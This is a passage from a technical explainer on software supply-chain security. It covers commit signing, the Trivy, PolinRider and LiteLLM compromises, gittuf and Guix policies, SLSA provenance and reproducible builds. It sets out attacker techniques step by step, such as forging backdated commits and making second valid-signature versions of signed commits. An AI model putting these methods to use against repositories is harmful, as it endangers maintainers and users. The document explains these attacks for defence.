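Sharma and Kancherla followed a smaller sample of 60 popular repositories, 15 from each of four fields, for five years. They excluded commits made by bots or on GitHub's website. About 10% of the remaining commits had a signature that GitHub had verified. The share was highest in security projects, at 28.35%, and lowest in machine-learning projects, at 2.55%. Fifteen repositories per field are too few for a precise estimate, but the gap is wide, and the machine-learning figure is the most relevant to a project like Ana and Ben's. Signing increased in the year after GitHub introduced vigilant mode in April 2021 and then declined.

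Sharma and Kancherla suspect that developers don't know about signing, find it hard to set up or struggle to manage keys on several computers. Some also doubt that it is worth the trouble. In June 2026 a developer of the desktop software KDE asked what one can learn from a stranger's signature, beyond the fact that two contributions came from the same person. Bednar (2026), in *PGP signing commits*, replied that the Linux kernel project uses signatures as a safeguard in case someone breaks into its servers. A signature adds little to the review of a newcomer's first patch, but it lets maintainers who already know each other's keys check the code without trusting the server.

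Even they can draw conclusions from a missing signature only if the supposed author always signs. Just 2.0% of the users in the study by Holtgrave and colleagues always signed.

### The Trivy compromise

Trivy, a tool from Aqua Security, scans software for known security holes. Many projects run it automatically through a GitHub action called trivy-action. In late February 2026, attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's automated processes and stole a powerful access token, according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). The maintainers replaced their credentials on 1 March but missed some, and the attackers kept their access.

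On 19 March the attackers force-pushed 76 of trivy-action's 77 version tags to malicious commits, according to the project's GitHub advisory, *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026). Two security companies counted 75 of 76. Burckhardt (2026), in *Trivy Under Attack Again*, reconstructed how the attackers made each commit. They took the project's latest files and replaced one script with a version that stole passwords and keys before running the normal scan, so users saw the output they expected. They also copied the author, committer, dates and message, including the pull request number, from the commit the tag had previously pointed to, so the history showed the usual names and dates.

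The attackers couldn't copy the original commits' signatures. Maintainers had merged those commits on GitHub's website, so GitHub had signed them. The malicious commits had different files and a different parent, so the old signatures weren't valid for them, and the attackers couldn't make new ones without GitHub's private key. Another clue was that some commits were dated 2021 or 2022 but had a parent from March 2026.

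Most users had no occasion to check the signatures, though nobody has published a count of those who did. When a project refers to an action by its tag, GitHub runs whatever commit the tag points to, signed or not. Burckhardt found over 10,000 workflow files (lists of a project's automated steps) that referred to trivy-action. The malicious tags stayed in place for about 12 hours. Anyone who opened one of the commits on GitHub would have seen no badge, but no warning either.

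GitHub misleadingly labelled the altered releases "Immutable" because its protection against later changes had locked in the malicious versions. Only one tag, 0.35.0, was not altered. The advisory attributes this to the same protection, which the maintainers had switched on before publishing that version, but Burckhardt thinks the attackers' program skipped the tag because they had used its commit as the base for all the others.

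Pinning protected projects better than any label did. Those that had pinned trivy-action to a safe commit were unaffected, unless the pinned version was from before 9 April 2025. Those older versions called a second action, setup-trivy, by its tag, and the attackers had also moved all seven of that action's tags.

The attackers also published a malicious version of Trivy itself, 0.69.4. To do this, they forged two more commits, one in the name of a Trivy maintainer and one in the name of Guillermo Rauch, the head of the software company Vercel. BoostSecurity's *20 Days Later* (2026) reports that neither commit was signed and neither repository required signatures. It concludes that requiring them would have blocked the attack.

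Such a rule would have stopped these commits, but probably not the attackers. They controlled an official service account, and if Garrett is right that commits made through GitHub's API are signed, they could have produced signed commits under that account's name. These would have been more conspicuous than commits in a maintainer's name. BoostSecurity also lists Aqua Security's GPG key and its passphrase among the secrets exposed during the malicious build, so a later attack could have carried the company's real signature.

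### One signed commit with several hashes

Investigators could tell the Trivy commits apart by their signatures. But a valid signature doesn't make a commit's hash unique. Ginesin showed in July 2026 how anyone can make a second version of a signed commit without the private key. The second version has the same files, parent, author and message, and a valid signature, but a different hash. This works because the commit hash covers the signature, and the same signature can often be written in more than one way.

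The most elegant case is ECDSA, a common signature scheme based on elliptic curves. An elliptic curve provides a set of points that can be added together. The scheme uses a fixed point G and a very large public number n, called the order, with the property that adding G to itself n times gives zero. Ana's public key is a point Q, which she gets by adding G to itself a secret number of times. Her signature is a pair of numbers (r, s). To check it against a message whose hash is z, a verifier computes the point

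R = (z/s)G + (r/s)Q

with the divisions carried out modulo n, and accepts the signature if the horizontal coordinate of R, also taken modulo n, equals r.

Replacing s with n − s is the same as replacing it with −s modulo n, so z/s and r/s both change sign, and the verifier gets −R instead of R. On these curves −R is the mirror image of R across the horizontal axis. The two points have the same horizontal coordinate, so the second signature (r, n − s), which takes one subtraction to make, passes whenever (r, s) does.

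The other schemes that Ginesin tested don't have this symmetry, but the data around the signature leaves room for changes. OpenPGP signatures include a region for optional notes that the signature doesn't cover, and an attacker can add a meaningless note there. S/MIME signatures record the lengths of their parts. The rules demand the shortest form, but a lenient program will also read a longer one, much as a person would read 032 as 32. Each change gives the commit a new hash, with these results:

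| Signature | What the attacker changes | Strict local check | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenPGP with ECDSA | s becomes n − s | Accepts | Verified |
| OpenPGP with RSA or EdDSA | Adds a note outside the signed part | Accepts | Verified |
| S/MIME | Writes a length in a longer form | Rejects | Verified |

This lets an attacker get around blocklists. Suppose Ana unknowingly signed a commit with a serious security hole, and the project blocks the commit's hash. A hostile mirror can offer the twin, which isn't on the list and still has Ana's valid signature. GitHub stores a separate, permanent "Verified" record for each version and doesn't indicate that their contents are the same. Moving to SHA-256 won't help, because the attack doesn't involve a hash collision.

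Ginesin sets out the attack's narrow limits. It can't change any code, and the attacker still needs a place to publish the twin and someone who will accept it. A dependency pinned to a full hash still resolves to the original commit. The attack also works only on the most recent signed commit in a history, because the attacker has to rewrite all later commits, which breaks any signatures on them.

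Blocking commits by hash was already a weak defence. An attacker who can sign commits, for instance with a stolen key, can get a new hash by changing the date or adding a space and signing again. Ginesin's method matters mainly when the attacker wants to reuse the signature of someone whose key they don't have.

Each variant has its own remedy. Forges can require S/MIME signatures to encode lengths in the shortest form, and programs that read OpenPGP signatures can ignore the uncovered region when they use a signature to identify a commit. For ECDSA, everyone can agree to accept only the smaller of s and n − s. Bitcoin adopted this rule after the same symmetry let people alter transaction identifiers. Every program that relies on unique hashes would have to enforce the rule, because both values pass an ordinary signature check.

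Ginesin reported the problem to the Git developers in January 2026 and to GitHub in March, and neither had fixed it by July. Until they fix it, a team can block a bad commit by the hash of its tree, which is the same in every twin. An attacker who can change even one file will still get around that block.

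## Rules for who may change a branch, and logs of every change

Git has no list of the keys that may change main in the example repository, so a stranger's signed commit passes the signature check just as Ben's does. Git doesn't sign refs either, so even if every commit has a valid signature, a user can't tell from the signatures whether main points to the commit the maintainers last put there. To keep out strangers' keys, a project needs a policy, meaning written rules on which keys may change which parts of a repository and with how many approvals. It also needs to protect its refs with a signed record of where each one has pointed.

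### Genuine commits in the wrong place

*On omitting commits and committing omissions* (Torres-Arias, Ammula and colleagues, 2016) showed how much a hostile Git server can do without forging anything. A branch on the server is a small file that contains the hash of one commit, so anyone who can write to the server can replace that hash with another in a text editor.

Suppose main consists of commits C0, C1 and C2, and C2 fixes a security hole. In a rollback attack, the server points main back at C1, which is validly signed but still has the hole. In a teleport attack, the server points main at a commit from another branch, such as an unfinished experiment. A maintainer who pulls main merges the experiment into their own copy, and their next push can carry it into the real main. A server can also delete a branch or a tag, which may hide a whole release.

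Tags are vulnerable even when developers sign them. Git checks that the signature on a tag is valid, but not that the tag is the one the user asked for, so a server can answer a request for the newest release with an older release's signed tag. Torres-Arias and colleagues warned GitHub that someone who intercepted a developer's connection could use this to make Python's package installer, pip, fetch a vulnerable version of the web framework Django.

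The server only has to keep up the deception until the victim has acted. It can then restore the ref and leave no trace. Signing each ref would not be enough, because the server could replay last month's signed ref together with last month's commit. Since version 2.2.0, Git has offered push certificates, in which developers sign a statement of what they pushed. But someone has to fetch and check these certificates outside Git's normal workflow, and people rarely use them.

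### Rules that the forge enforces

Most projects rely on the forge to control who may change a branch. In GitHub's settings, Ben can forbid force pushes to main, require signed commits or require a second person's approval before a merge. The forge keeps these settings outside the repository, so someone who downloads a copy doesn't get them and can't check whether the forge applied them.

Yelgundhalli and colleagues point out that one administrator can switch off a rule, push a change that breaks it and switch the rule back on. The only record is in a log that the forge keeps. Administrators also can't log in with fewer powers for everyday work, so anyone who steals their session gets all their powers. In 2018 an attacker took over an administrator's account at Gentoo, a Linux distribution. The attacker locked out the other developers and pushed malicious changes to Gentoo's repositories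 on GitHub, which branch rules couldn't prevent because the account had the power to change them.

GitHub has recently made it harder to commit under another person's name. According to GitHub's *Push attribution for commits in limited public preview* (2026), the site now shows which account pushed each commit, next to the author and committer. An optional rule called "Committer must match pusher" rejects a push unless the committer's email address is one the pusher has verified. The rule doesn't check the author field, so an attacker can still put someone else's name there. When the feature launched in October, only some corporate customers could use it. Users still have to trust GitHub's record of who pushed.

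### Guix and the parent commit's list

GNU Guix keeps its rule inside the repository, where anyone can check it, in a file listing the keys that may sign commits. As Courtès explains, Guix accepts a commit only if its signature comes from a key on the list in the parent commit. The new commit's own list doesn't count, so nobody can add their key and use it in the same commit. For a merge, the key must be on the lists of all the parent commits.

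Suppose the example project adopts this rule and has a second maintainer, Carla:

| Commit | Parent | Signed with the key of | Keys on its list | Guix's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Ben | Ben, Carla | Trusted start |
| 2 | 1 | Ben | Ben, Carla, Ana | Accepts |
| 3 | 2 | Ana | Ben, Carla, Ana | Accepts |
| 4 | 3 | Carla | Carla, Ana | Accepts |
| 5 | 4 | Ben | Carla, Ana | Rejects |
| 4b | 3 | Ben | Ben | Accepts |

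Ben adds Ana's key in commit 2. Ana couldn't have added it herself, because the list in commit 1 doesn't include her. Carla then learns that someone has stolen Ben's key, and removes the key from the list in commit 4. When the thief signs commit 5 with it, Guix rejects the commit.

Ben's earlier commits remain valid because Guix checks each one against the list in force at that point in the chain. This avoids the faults of GitHub's badge, which remains after a key is revoked, and of Git's list of revoked keys, which invalidates everything a listed key ever signed. Guix needs only the commit's position in the history, not the time of the signature.

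In the last row, the thief instead builds on commit 3, where Ben's key is still on the list, and removes everyone else. Users who already have commit 4 are safe, since Guix refuses an update that doesn't descend from the commit they have. But if a hostile server shows a new user only 4b, that user can't tell that the maintainers had made commit 4.

Under the Guix rule, anyone who steals a listed key can add and remove other keys. Yelgundhalli and colleagues note that Guix can't restrict a key to particular branches or files. Guix also keeps no record of pushes.

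### gittuf's log of every push

Yelgundhalli and colleagues designed gittuf, an add-on for Git, to provide both. To record pushes, they extended the reference state log, an idea from the 2016 paper. All the developers share this log, which is a hash chain with one signed entry for each change to a ref. When Ben pushes main, gittuf writes an entry on his laptop, signs it with his key and sends it with his commits. Gittuf stores the log in the repository under a separate ref, so it works on existing forges.

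Each entry contains the name of the ref, the commit it now points to, a serial number and the hash of the previous entry. A short log might look like this:

| Entry | Ref | Now points to | Signed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Policy | First set of rules | Ben |
| 2 | main | C1 | Ben |
| 3 | main | C2 | Carla |

If the server offers C1 as the latest version of main, a user with this log can see that C2 is missing. To hide C2, the server would also have to withhold entry 3, and Carla would discover this the next time she fetched the log. The server could show Carla one log and everyone else another. But a hash ties each entry to the one before it, so the server couldn't move Carla's next entry into the other log without her key. It would have to keep Carla and the other users on separate logs indefinitely.

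A server can still hide recent changes from a user by sending an old log with the matching old commits. Yelgundhalli and colleagues leave this attack out of their threat model, because developers also talk by email and chat and would soon notice. That is plausible for a team that works together every day, but someone who only downloads the inference library may have no contact with the developers. According to its design document, gittuf doesn't guarantee an up-to-date log.

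### Delegated rules and approval thresholds

A gittuf policy begins with a file that lists the owners' keys and a threshold, the minimum number of owners who must sign a change to that file. Further files contain the rules for branches, tags and folders. The example project, now with a third maintainer called Dev, might choose these:

- A change to main needs signatures from two of Ben, Carla and Dev.
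- A change to the weights folder needs Carla's signature.
- Carla may authorise other people to change the weights folder.

The third rule is a delegation. It lets Carla give a new model trainer access without involving the owners, but neither she nor someone who steals her key can give anyone access to the inference library.

Under these rules, Ana's fix to the library would reach main as follows:

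1. Carla reviews the fix and signs an approval. It names the branch, the commit that main points to now and the hash of the tree that main will have after the merge.
2. Ben merges the fix, signs a log entry and pushes both.
3. Any user's copy of gittuf looks up the policy in force at that entry. It checks that Carla's approval and Ben's entry provide two valid signatures, and that the tree is the one Carla approved.

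Carla approves a tree because she can't predict the hash of the final commit, which depends on the time of the merge. Her approval defeats the partial merge that Afzali and colleagues described. If a forge left out the second half of Ana's branch, the tree would be different and the approval wouldn't match. The approval also names main's current commit, so nobody can reuse it later to move the branch backwards.

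When the owners change the policy, gittuf uses the old version to check that enough of the previous owners have signed the new one. Removing a developer's key leaves their earlier signatures valid, as in Guix.

A single honest user who runs these checks can detect a violation, and one with push access can also repair it. gittuf marks the bad entry as revoked, along with all later entries for the same branch, since those changes build on the bad one. It then adds a new commit that restores the last good state of the files. Developers have to reapply any good changes made after the bad one.

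Any key may sign for a ref that no gittuf rule covers. A project that protected main but forgot its version tags would let an attacker move them, as Trivy's attackers did. All developers also have to use gittuf, because pushes made without it aren't recorded in its log. GitHub's merge button is a particular problem. The gittuf project has an app that records approvals on the website, but GitHub still makes the merge itself and has no key in the policy.

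### What gittuf costs, and a flaw in it

Yelgundhalli and colleagues measured the costs by adding log entries to the existing histories of two large projects, Git itself and Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers. The log and policy increased the compressed size of Git's repository from 273 to 283 MiB, or 3.6%, and that of Kubernetes from 1,171 to 1,189 MiB, or 1.5%. Checking took longer when there were rules for individual folders:

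| Repository and rules | 10 pushes | 100 pushes | 1,000 pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git, branch and tags | 0.7 s | 0.7 s | 1.5 s |
| Kubernetes, branch only | 1.0 s | 2.7 s | 22.1 s |
| Kubernetes, branch and folders | 2.9 s | 47.1 s | 412.7 s |

The bottom row is a demanding test, with 30 folder rules covering almost 12,000 files and more than 2,400 keys. A developer fetching a day's changes would wait a few seconds. Someone catching up on a thousand pushes would wait nearly seven minutes, which is tolerable for a person but could annoy a team whose build machines start from scratch each time.

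The paper also goes through seven past attacks on repositories and concludes that gittuf can protect against all of them. This conclusion is based on published accounts of the attacks, not an experiment, and it assumes the attackers didn't have the right signing keys. In the attack on Top.gg, a directory of bots for the chat service Discord, the intruders probably stole a developer's browser cookies and made their commit on GitHub's website. They don't seem to have had the developer's SSH keys, which they would have needed to sign a valid log entry.

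gittuf later turned out to have a rollback problem of its own. The security company Mondoo describes how someone with push access to the log could add an entry that pointed to an old policy. gittuf checked whether enough of the current owners had signed that policy, but not whether it was newer than the one it replaced. Suppose the owners had raised the threshold for main from one signature to two. The attacker could bring back the old policy, with its genuine signatures, and then need only one.

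Only the forge itself or people who could push to the log could attempt the attack. It failed if the owners had changed so much that too few of the current owners had signed the old policy. Version 0.14.0 fixed the flaw by giving each policy a number that rises with every update.

Few projects use gittuf so far, and no major forge has built it in. The 2025 paper mentions a trial at the financial-data company Bloomberg and some projects under the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) and the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, including gittuf's own repository. By May 2025 OpenSSF had promoted gittuf from its "sandbox" stage to "incubating".

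### A signed first commit, and SLSA's source levels

Guix and gittuf both need a trustworthy starting point. Guix users get theirs with the installer, while gittuf users have to obtain the owners' first keys separately or trust the keys they receive on first contact.

Blockchain Commons' Open Integrity project uses a repository's first commit as the starting point. The founder makes this commit empty, signs it with an SSH key and states in its message that the key may authorise others through a list of permitted signers. Existing signers can later update the list. The commit's hash permanently identifies the project on any forge. Keeping the commit empty also gives an attacker less room to prepare a SHA-1 collision.

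Users still have to get this hash from a reliable source, but only once, because it stays the same for the life of the project. Ben's project can't easily adopt the scheme, since adding a new first commit would change the hash of every later one.

SLSA deals with a different problem, which is how an outsider can tell how strictly a project controls its source code. Version 1.2 of the framework added a Source Track with four levels, each of which includes the ones below it:

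| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | The project uses a version control system. |
| 2 | Nobody can rewrite a protected branch's history, and the forge issues a signed record of each change. |
| 3 | The forge continuously enforces the project's own technical rules on protected branches and tags. |
| 4 | Two trusted people must agree to every change on a protected branch. |

These levels describe what a project requires of its forge, and the evidence comes from the forge. A high level therefore gives little assurance against attacker 3, who controls the forge. gittuf's signed log could supply evidence that users can check for themselves.

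### PolinRider and the key on the infected machine

PolinRider is a hard case for all these rules, because its malware acts from a genuine developer's computer. The victim often catches it from a fake job interview that includes a coding test. A script then tampers with the victim's repositories in these steps, according to the security company Trend Micro:

1. It reads the author, date and message of the latest commit.
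2. It sets the computer's clock to that date.
3. It adds the malicious code and has Git replace the commit with an altered one that has the same details, skipping the checks Git would normally run first.
4. It corrects the clock and force-pushes the result.

OpenSourceMalware's *PolinRider Caused Dozens of npm, Go, PHP Compromises* (2026) points out that the malicious changes reach GitHub from the victim's usual computer, with the usual SSH key and account. The malware alters whatever repositories the victim has access to, rather than ones the attackers pick.

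OpenSourceMalware's *PolinRider Confirmed Footprint Grows 6.5x Since March* (2026) counted 675 repositories affected by the campaign in early March and 4,367 by July. Apiiro counted 7,609 in November, though its total may not be strictly comparable. ThreatRoundup reports that the malware altered 2,040 of those repositories between 27 October and 6 November.

The malicious code is usually in a file that reviewers skip. In 94% of the repositories found in July, it was in a build configuration file. The attackers have also sent malicious pull requests to well-known projects, including LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications. A newer version of the malicious code targets Python, the main language of AI software. The Hacker News reported in November 2026 that researchers had found this version in 375 repositories, sometimes in a file that runs when a developer tests the project.

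Some of the malicious commits didn't involve a force push. OpenSourceMalware compared the commit dates of 16 infected packages for the Go programming language with a public archive of GitHub activity and found that 11 were false. One commit was dated December 2024, but someone had pushed it in June 2026 with an ordinary push on top of the developer's last real commit. Go's package server keeps a permanent copy of each version it has served, so the malicious versions remained available after GitHub or the owners had removed many of the accounts.

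The next table shows how the rules in this section would treat a rewritten commit and a backdated new one, assuming that the malware can push but can't change the project's settings.

| Rule | Signing key out of the malware's reach | Malware can use the signing key |
|---|---|---|
| Committer must match pusher | Accepts both | Accepts both |
| No force pushes | Blocks only the rewrite | Blocks only the rewrite |
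| Every commit signed | Blocks both | Accepts both |
| Guix | Rejects both | Rejects the rewrite, but only for existing users |
| gittuf, one signature | Exposes both | Accepts and records both |
| gittuf, two people's signatures | Exposes both | Exposes both |

GitHub's new rule fails because the committer and the pusher are the same person. It would have worked better against a similar campaign in March 2026, in which attackers took over accounts and rewrote commits from elsewhere. StepSecurity found that many of those commits had "null" as the committer's email address, which can't match a verified address.

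Banning force pushes is the simplest useful measure. It doesn't depend on keys, and it is part of SLSA's Level 2. However, PolinRider's victims are mostly individuals who own their repositories, and malware with an owner's full access could lift the ban before force-pushing.

Signature rules work only if the malware can't get a signature. Many developers set Git to sign every commit automatically, so Git would sign the altered commit too, unless the key required a passphrase. gittuf has the same weakness, because it signs a log entry whenever the developer's machine pushes. A hardware key that needs a touch for each signature is safer than a security chip that signs on request, though a busy developer may touch it without checking why a signature was requested.

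Even when the malware can use the key, gittuf's log would permanently record that main had moved to a commit that didn't descend from the previous one. A commit dated 2024 would also stand out if its log entry came after entries from 2026. But investigators would have to check the log to notice either change, because the policy would treat both as authorised.

Requiring two people's signatures is the only rule in the table that catches both methods once the malware can use one key. The second person still has to notice a few strange lines in a configuration file. Most of PolinRider's victims couldn't use this rule, since 93.5% of the repositories found in July belonged to personal accounts, and many such projects have nobody else to approve a change. Larger projects have to make sure the two approvals come from two people, because an attacker with enough stolen tokens can give both.

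## From reviewed source code to published package

Even if two maintainers of the example project approve every change to main, and every user can check that they did, someone who installs the library from PyPI doesn't receive main. They receive a wheel, a zip archive of ready-to-install files that a person or a build service made from some source code and uploaded. PyPI checks that the uploader may publish under the project's name, but it doesn't compare the wheel with the repository. Anyone who can upload can therefore send users code that no reviewer has seen. Attackers did this to LiteLLM in March 2026. In October, LiteLLM's users received malware again, despite the defences the company had added since March.

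### Two LiteLLM versions that were never in the repository

LiteLLM is a tempting target because many organisations run it as a gateway, a central server that stores their keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI providers. One infected server can expose all of those keys (Park, 2026, *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*).

The March theft began when LiteLLM's build process installed the hijacked version of Trivy. The process installed the newest Trivy on each run without pinning it, according to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, and the malware stole a token for publishing on PyPI. On 24 March the attackers used the token to upload versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's build process. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they were online from 10:39 UTC for about 40 minutes. Both versions had a credential stealer in the gateway's code. Version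 1.82.8 also had a .pth file, which Python reads whenever it starts, so the malware ran even in programs that never used LiteLLM.

Many people could get LiteLLM without choosing it, because tools such as MLflow and CrewAI install it as a dependency. SOCRadar adds that an August 2026 analysis dates the start of the exposure to before the 40-minute window. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that more than 2,500 organisations may have lost credentials.

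The attackers never made a commit to LiteLLM's GitHub repository, so commit signatures and branch rules could not detect the attack. Comparing the published wheel with the source would have exposed it. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, from the AI company Mozilla.ai, advises users to unzip a wheel and make this comparison.

LiteLLM afterwards checked 20 PyPI packages and 20 Docker images (programs packed together with everything they need to run) from earlier releases. For each one it computed the SHA-256 hash, searched for known traces of the malware and compared the contents with the corresponding commit. All 40 were clean. Users of the official Docker image were not affected by the attack, because that image pins its dependencies.

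### The fields of a provenance attestation

Few users will unzip every package they install. A provenance attestation lets a program check where a file came from. Willison, in *PyPI now supports digital attestations*, shows a real one, for a test release of a Python tool called llm:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | publish.yml on simonw/llm | The workflow that published the file, and its repository |
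| Statement type | in-toto Statement, version 1 | The general format of the attestation |
| Predicate type | PyPI publish, version 1 | The kind of claim it makes |
| Subject name | llm-0.18a0-py3-none-any.whl | The file |
| Subject digest | dde98995… | The file's SHA-256 hash |
| Transparency entry | 148798240 | The number of its entry in the public log Rekor |

The publisher field relies on a PyPI feature called Trusted Publishing. Maintainers register with PyPI in advance which workflow in which repository may publish their project's packages. When that workflow runs, GitHub gives it a short-lived token that identifies the workflow and repository, and PyPI accepts the upload if both match the registration. The project no longer needs a long-lived PyPI token like the one stolen from LiteLLM. The workflow can also use its GitHub identity to sign the attestation through Sigstore, without a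 stored key.

The predicate is the claim that the attestation makes about the file. PyPI's "publish" claim is a modest one, since it links the file to a workflow but doesn't describe how the workflow made it. SLSA defines a fuller kind of provenance. For version 1.4 of the example project, it might contain these fields:

- **Subject:** the wheel's name and hash.
- **Builder:** the service that ran the build.
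- **Build type:** the kind of build, which determines how to read the other fields.
- **External parameters:** the choices that someone outside the build service could make, such as the repository and the tag v1.4.
- **Resolved dependencies:** the things the build fetched, ideally including the exact commit behind the tag. This list may be incomplete.
- **Run details:** an identifier for the run, with its start and finish times.

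A careful user's software would check the wheel in four steps:

1. It hashes the wheel and compares the result with the subject's hash.
2. It checks the signature and, for keyless signing, confirms that the certificate was valid at the time.
3. It checks that the signer is a build service or workflow the user trusts.
4. It compares the source repository, the commit and the parameters with the values the user expects.

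A program that stops after step 2 will accept a valid attestation from anybody, including an attacker who built the wheel from their own repository. The later steps require the user to know that the library's source code belongs in Ben's repository. They can't learn this from the attestation itself, so they need another trusted source, much as they do for a hash.

### What the SLSA Build levels guarantee

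An attestation is useful only if the people who can influence a build can't falsify it. SLSA grades this protection in its Build Track, which is separate from its Source Track.

| Build level | Main requirement | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Users know nothing about the build. |
| 1 | A record describes how the build was made. | The record may be unsigned and easy to forge. |
| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record. | A malicious build may be able to interfere with the service or with other builds. |
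| 3 | The service isolates builds from each other and keeps its signing secrets away from the build steps. | The service itself may be compromised, or the source may be malicious. |

If Ben built version 1.4 on his laptop and wrote the record himself, the project could reach Level 1, but malware on the laptop could change both the wheel and the record. At Level 2, the thief would have to go through the build service. Level 3 also addresses the intruder who uses one build to plant a tool that infects the next, because it requires that no build affect another without permission.

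The levels don't rate the source. A Level 3 service can build an attacker's repository in isolation and issue an attestation that accurately lists that repository as the source. A level also applies to only one package, so the wheel may reach Level 3 even if its dependencies have no provenance.

### Mini Shai-Hulud

On 11 May 2026 Aikido Security discovered a campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud. The attackers had published malicious versions of over 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update*. One was version 2.4.6 of mistralai, the Python library for the AI company Mistral's models. Its malware ran when a program imported the library. LiteLLM was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service directly instead of using the library.

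Whether each package had valid provenance depends on how the attackers published it. With a stolen publishing token, they could upload a package from any computer, but it would have no attestation from the official workflow, and a user who required one would reject the package. If the attackers instead got their code into the official workflow, the package could receive a genuine attestation and would pass a check of its publisher.

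### October 2026: the official pipeline builds the attacker's code

After March, LiteLLM prepared for another stolen publishing token by moving its release workflow into a separate repository, adopting Trusted Publishing, making version tags on Docker Hub unchangeable and signing its Docker images. LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* also listed isolated environments, short-lived credentials and release auditing among its goals. The company planned to add SLSA build provenance.

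Mozilla.ai publishes its library, a competitor to LiteLLM, only through Trusted Publishing. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* concludes that a compromised developer account therefore "cannot be used to publish a malicious package". The October attack on LiteLLM showed that this is not true in general.

The account below is based on Jensen and Wang's *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (2026) and The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). Times are in UTC.

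| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 May | A settings file in a public LiteLLM repository exposes the master key to an internal platform for AI agents. LiteLLM removes the commit with a force push but doesn't revoke the key. |
| 10 October | The attacker uses the key to enter the platform and takes a GitHub token with the powers of the organisation's owner. |
| 10 October, 22:11 | The attacker starts running workflows that steal two engineers' GitHub tokens. |
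| 21 October, 10:08 to 11:08 | The attacker overrides branch protection and points the release workflow at a lookalike repository. |
| 11:39 | LiteLLM 1.107.0 appears on PyPI. |
| 11:46 | The malicious Docker images appear. |
| 11:53 | The attacker starts deleting records of the workflow runs. |
| 12:06 | A researcher at the security company Upwind reports the attack. |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the release. |
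| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing or replacing the Docker Hub images. |

The lookalike repository was Berri-AI/litellm, while the real one is BerriAI/litellm. The attacker first tried to merge this change normally but couldn't get the approvals. They then used the owner's token to disable the restrictions and pushed the change. The token came from a session that had already passed two-factor authentication, so GitHub didn't ask for a second factor before these sensitive actions.

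As a further safeguard, a release started by a LiteLLM engineer normally needs approval from a special account that works only on a physical device in the company's office. The company had relaxed this rule earlier that week to speed up releases, so one engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker had two engineers' tokens and used one for each step. Jensen and Wang think the owner's token would have been enough to remove the rule anyway, but that the attacker preferred to leave fewer suspicious log entries.

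LiteLLM said its pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. Trusted Publishing accepted the upload, as designed, because it came from the permitted workflow. Trusted Publishing had left attackers no PyPI token to steal, but anyone who could change that workflow now controlled what went to PyPI.

The attacker's image also took over the rolling Docker tags "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable", which people use to get the newest version automatically, so unchangeable version tags couldn't protect those users. Martin reports that within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud accounts to see which AI models they could reach.

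### A valid signature on the wrong source

A user who checked the signature on the October Docker image would have found it valid, because it was made with LiteLLM's real key. Checking an attestation of the image's source might have caught the attack, if the attestation recorded the right information.

Jensen and Wang don't say whether 1.107.0 had a PyPI attestation or, if it did, what source it named. For a GitHub workflow, the certificate behind a Sigstore signature describes the repository where the workflow runs, but doesn't list other repositories that the workflow downloads. LiteLLM's workflow runs in BerriAI/project-releaser and fetches the library's source from elsewhere. An attestation for 1.107.0 would therefore probably have named project-releaser, as would an attestation for an honest release.

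On that assumption, a verifier who required project-releaser would have accepted the malicious version. One who required BerriAI/litellm would have rejected it, along with every honest release made this way. A stricter verifier could have required a particular commit of project-releaser. This check would have rejected the malicious version because the attacker had to change the workflow, which gave it a new commit hash. It would also have rejected honest releases after every legitimate change to the workflow until someone reviewed the change and updated the expected hash.

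A full SLSA provenance record could have listed Berri-AI/litellm among the sources the build fetched. Software checking for the exact repository name would have rejected it, though a person might have missed the hyphen. This check works only if the build service, not the workflow, records the source, because an attacker who can edit the workflow could enter the real repository's name. LiteLLM could avoid the problem by running the build in the source repository, because GitHub's certificate would then identify the source and its commit.

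The table compares the PyPI packages from both attacks. It assumes that LiteLLM's legitimate releases already had the relevant attestations in March, although they would not have had them while the company was publishing with an ordinary token.

| What the user checks | March versions | October version |
|---|---|---|
| The file matches the hash on PyPI | Accepts | Accepts |
| The official workflow published the file | Rejects | Accepts |
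| The workflow ran from a commit the user had approved | Rejects | Rejects |
| The build fetched the expected source | Rejects | Rejects, if the build service recorded the source |
| The contents match the public source | Rejects | Rejects |

### Rebuilding the package

The last row needs no attestation, but it is harder to apply than it looks. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, compared the October release with LiteLLM's public history. PyPI had the wheels and a source archive, which is meant to contain the files needed to build them. A new line in the archive's build settings made the build tool copy the contents of a folder called "cook" into the wheel, which added three malicious files. The folder was missing from the source archive, and neither it nor the new line appeared in any public commit.

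The tag v1.107.0 pointed to a commit whose settings gave the version as 1.108.0. The source archive more closely matched a later commit but still differed from it in five existing files. One was the settings file with the malicious line. The other four had a harmless extra line that was also present in earlier, legitimate releases. A program that required an exact match would therefore have flagged legitimate LiteLLM releases too, and users might have learned to ignore its warnings.

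Reproducible builds remove such differences. A build is reproducible if anyone who starts with the same source and tools gets a file that is identical byte for byte. Ordinary builds often aren't reproducible, because a tool may write the current time into the wheel, add files in whatever order the disk returns them or include the name of the build folder. Different compiler versions can also produce different machine code from the same source.

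To make version 1.4 reproducible, Ben would pin every build tool, replace the current time with a fixed date, sort the files and remove folder names that vary between machines. Carla and an outside group could then each build the wheel and compare its SHA-256 hash with the one on PyPI. An intruder who altered the official build would have to alter the other builds in the same way to avoid a mismatch. LiteLLM's October release had seven wheels for different systems, so its checkers would need a matching build environment for each.

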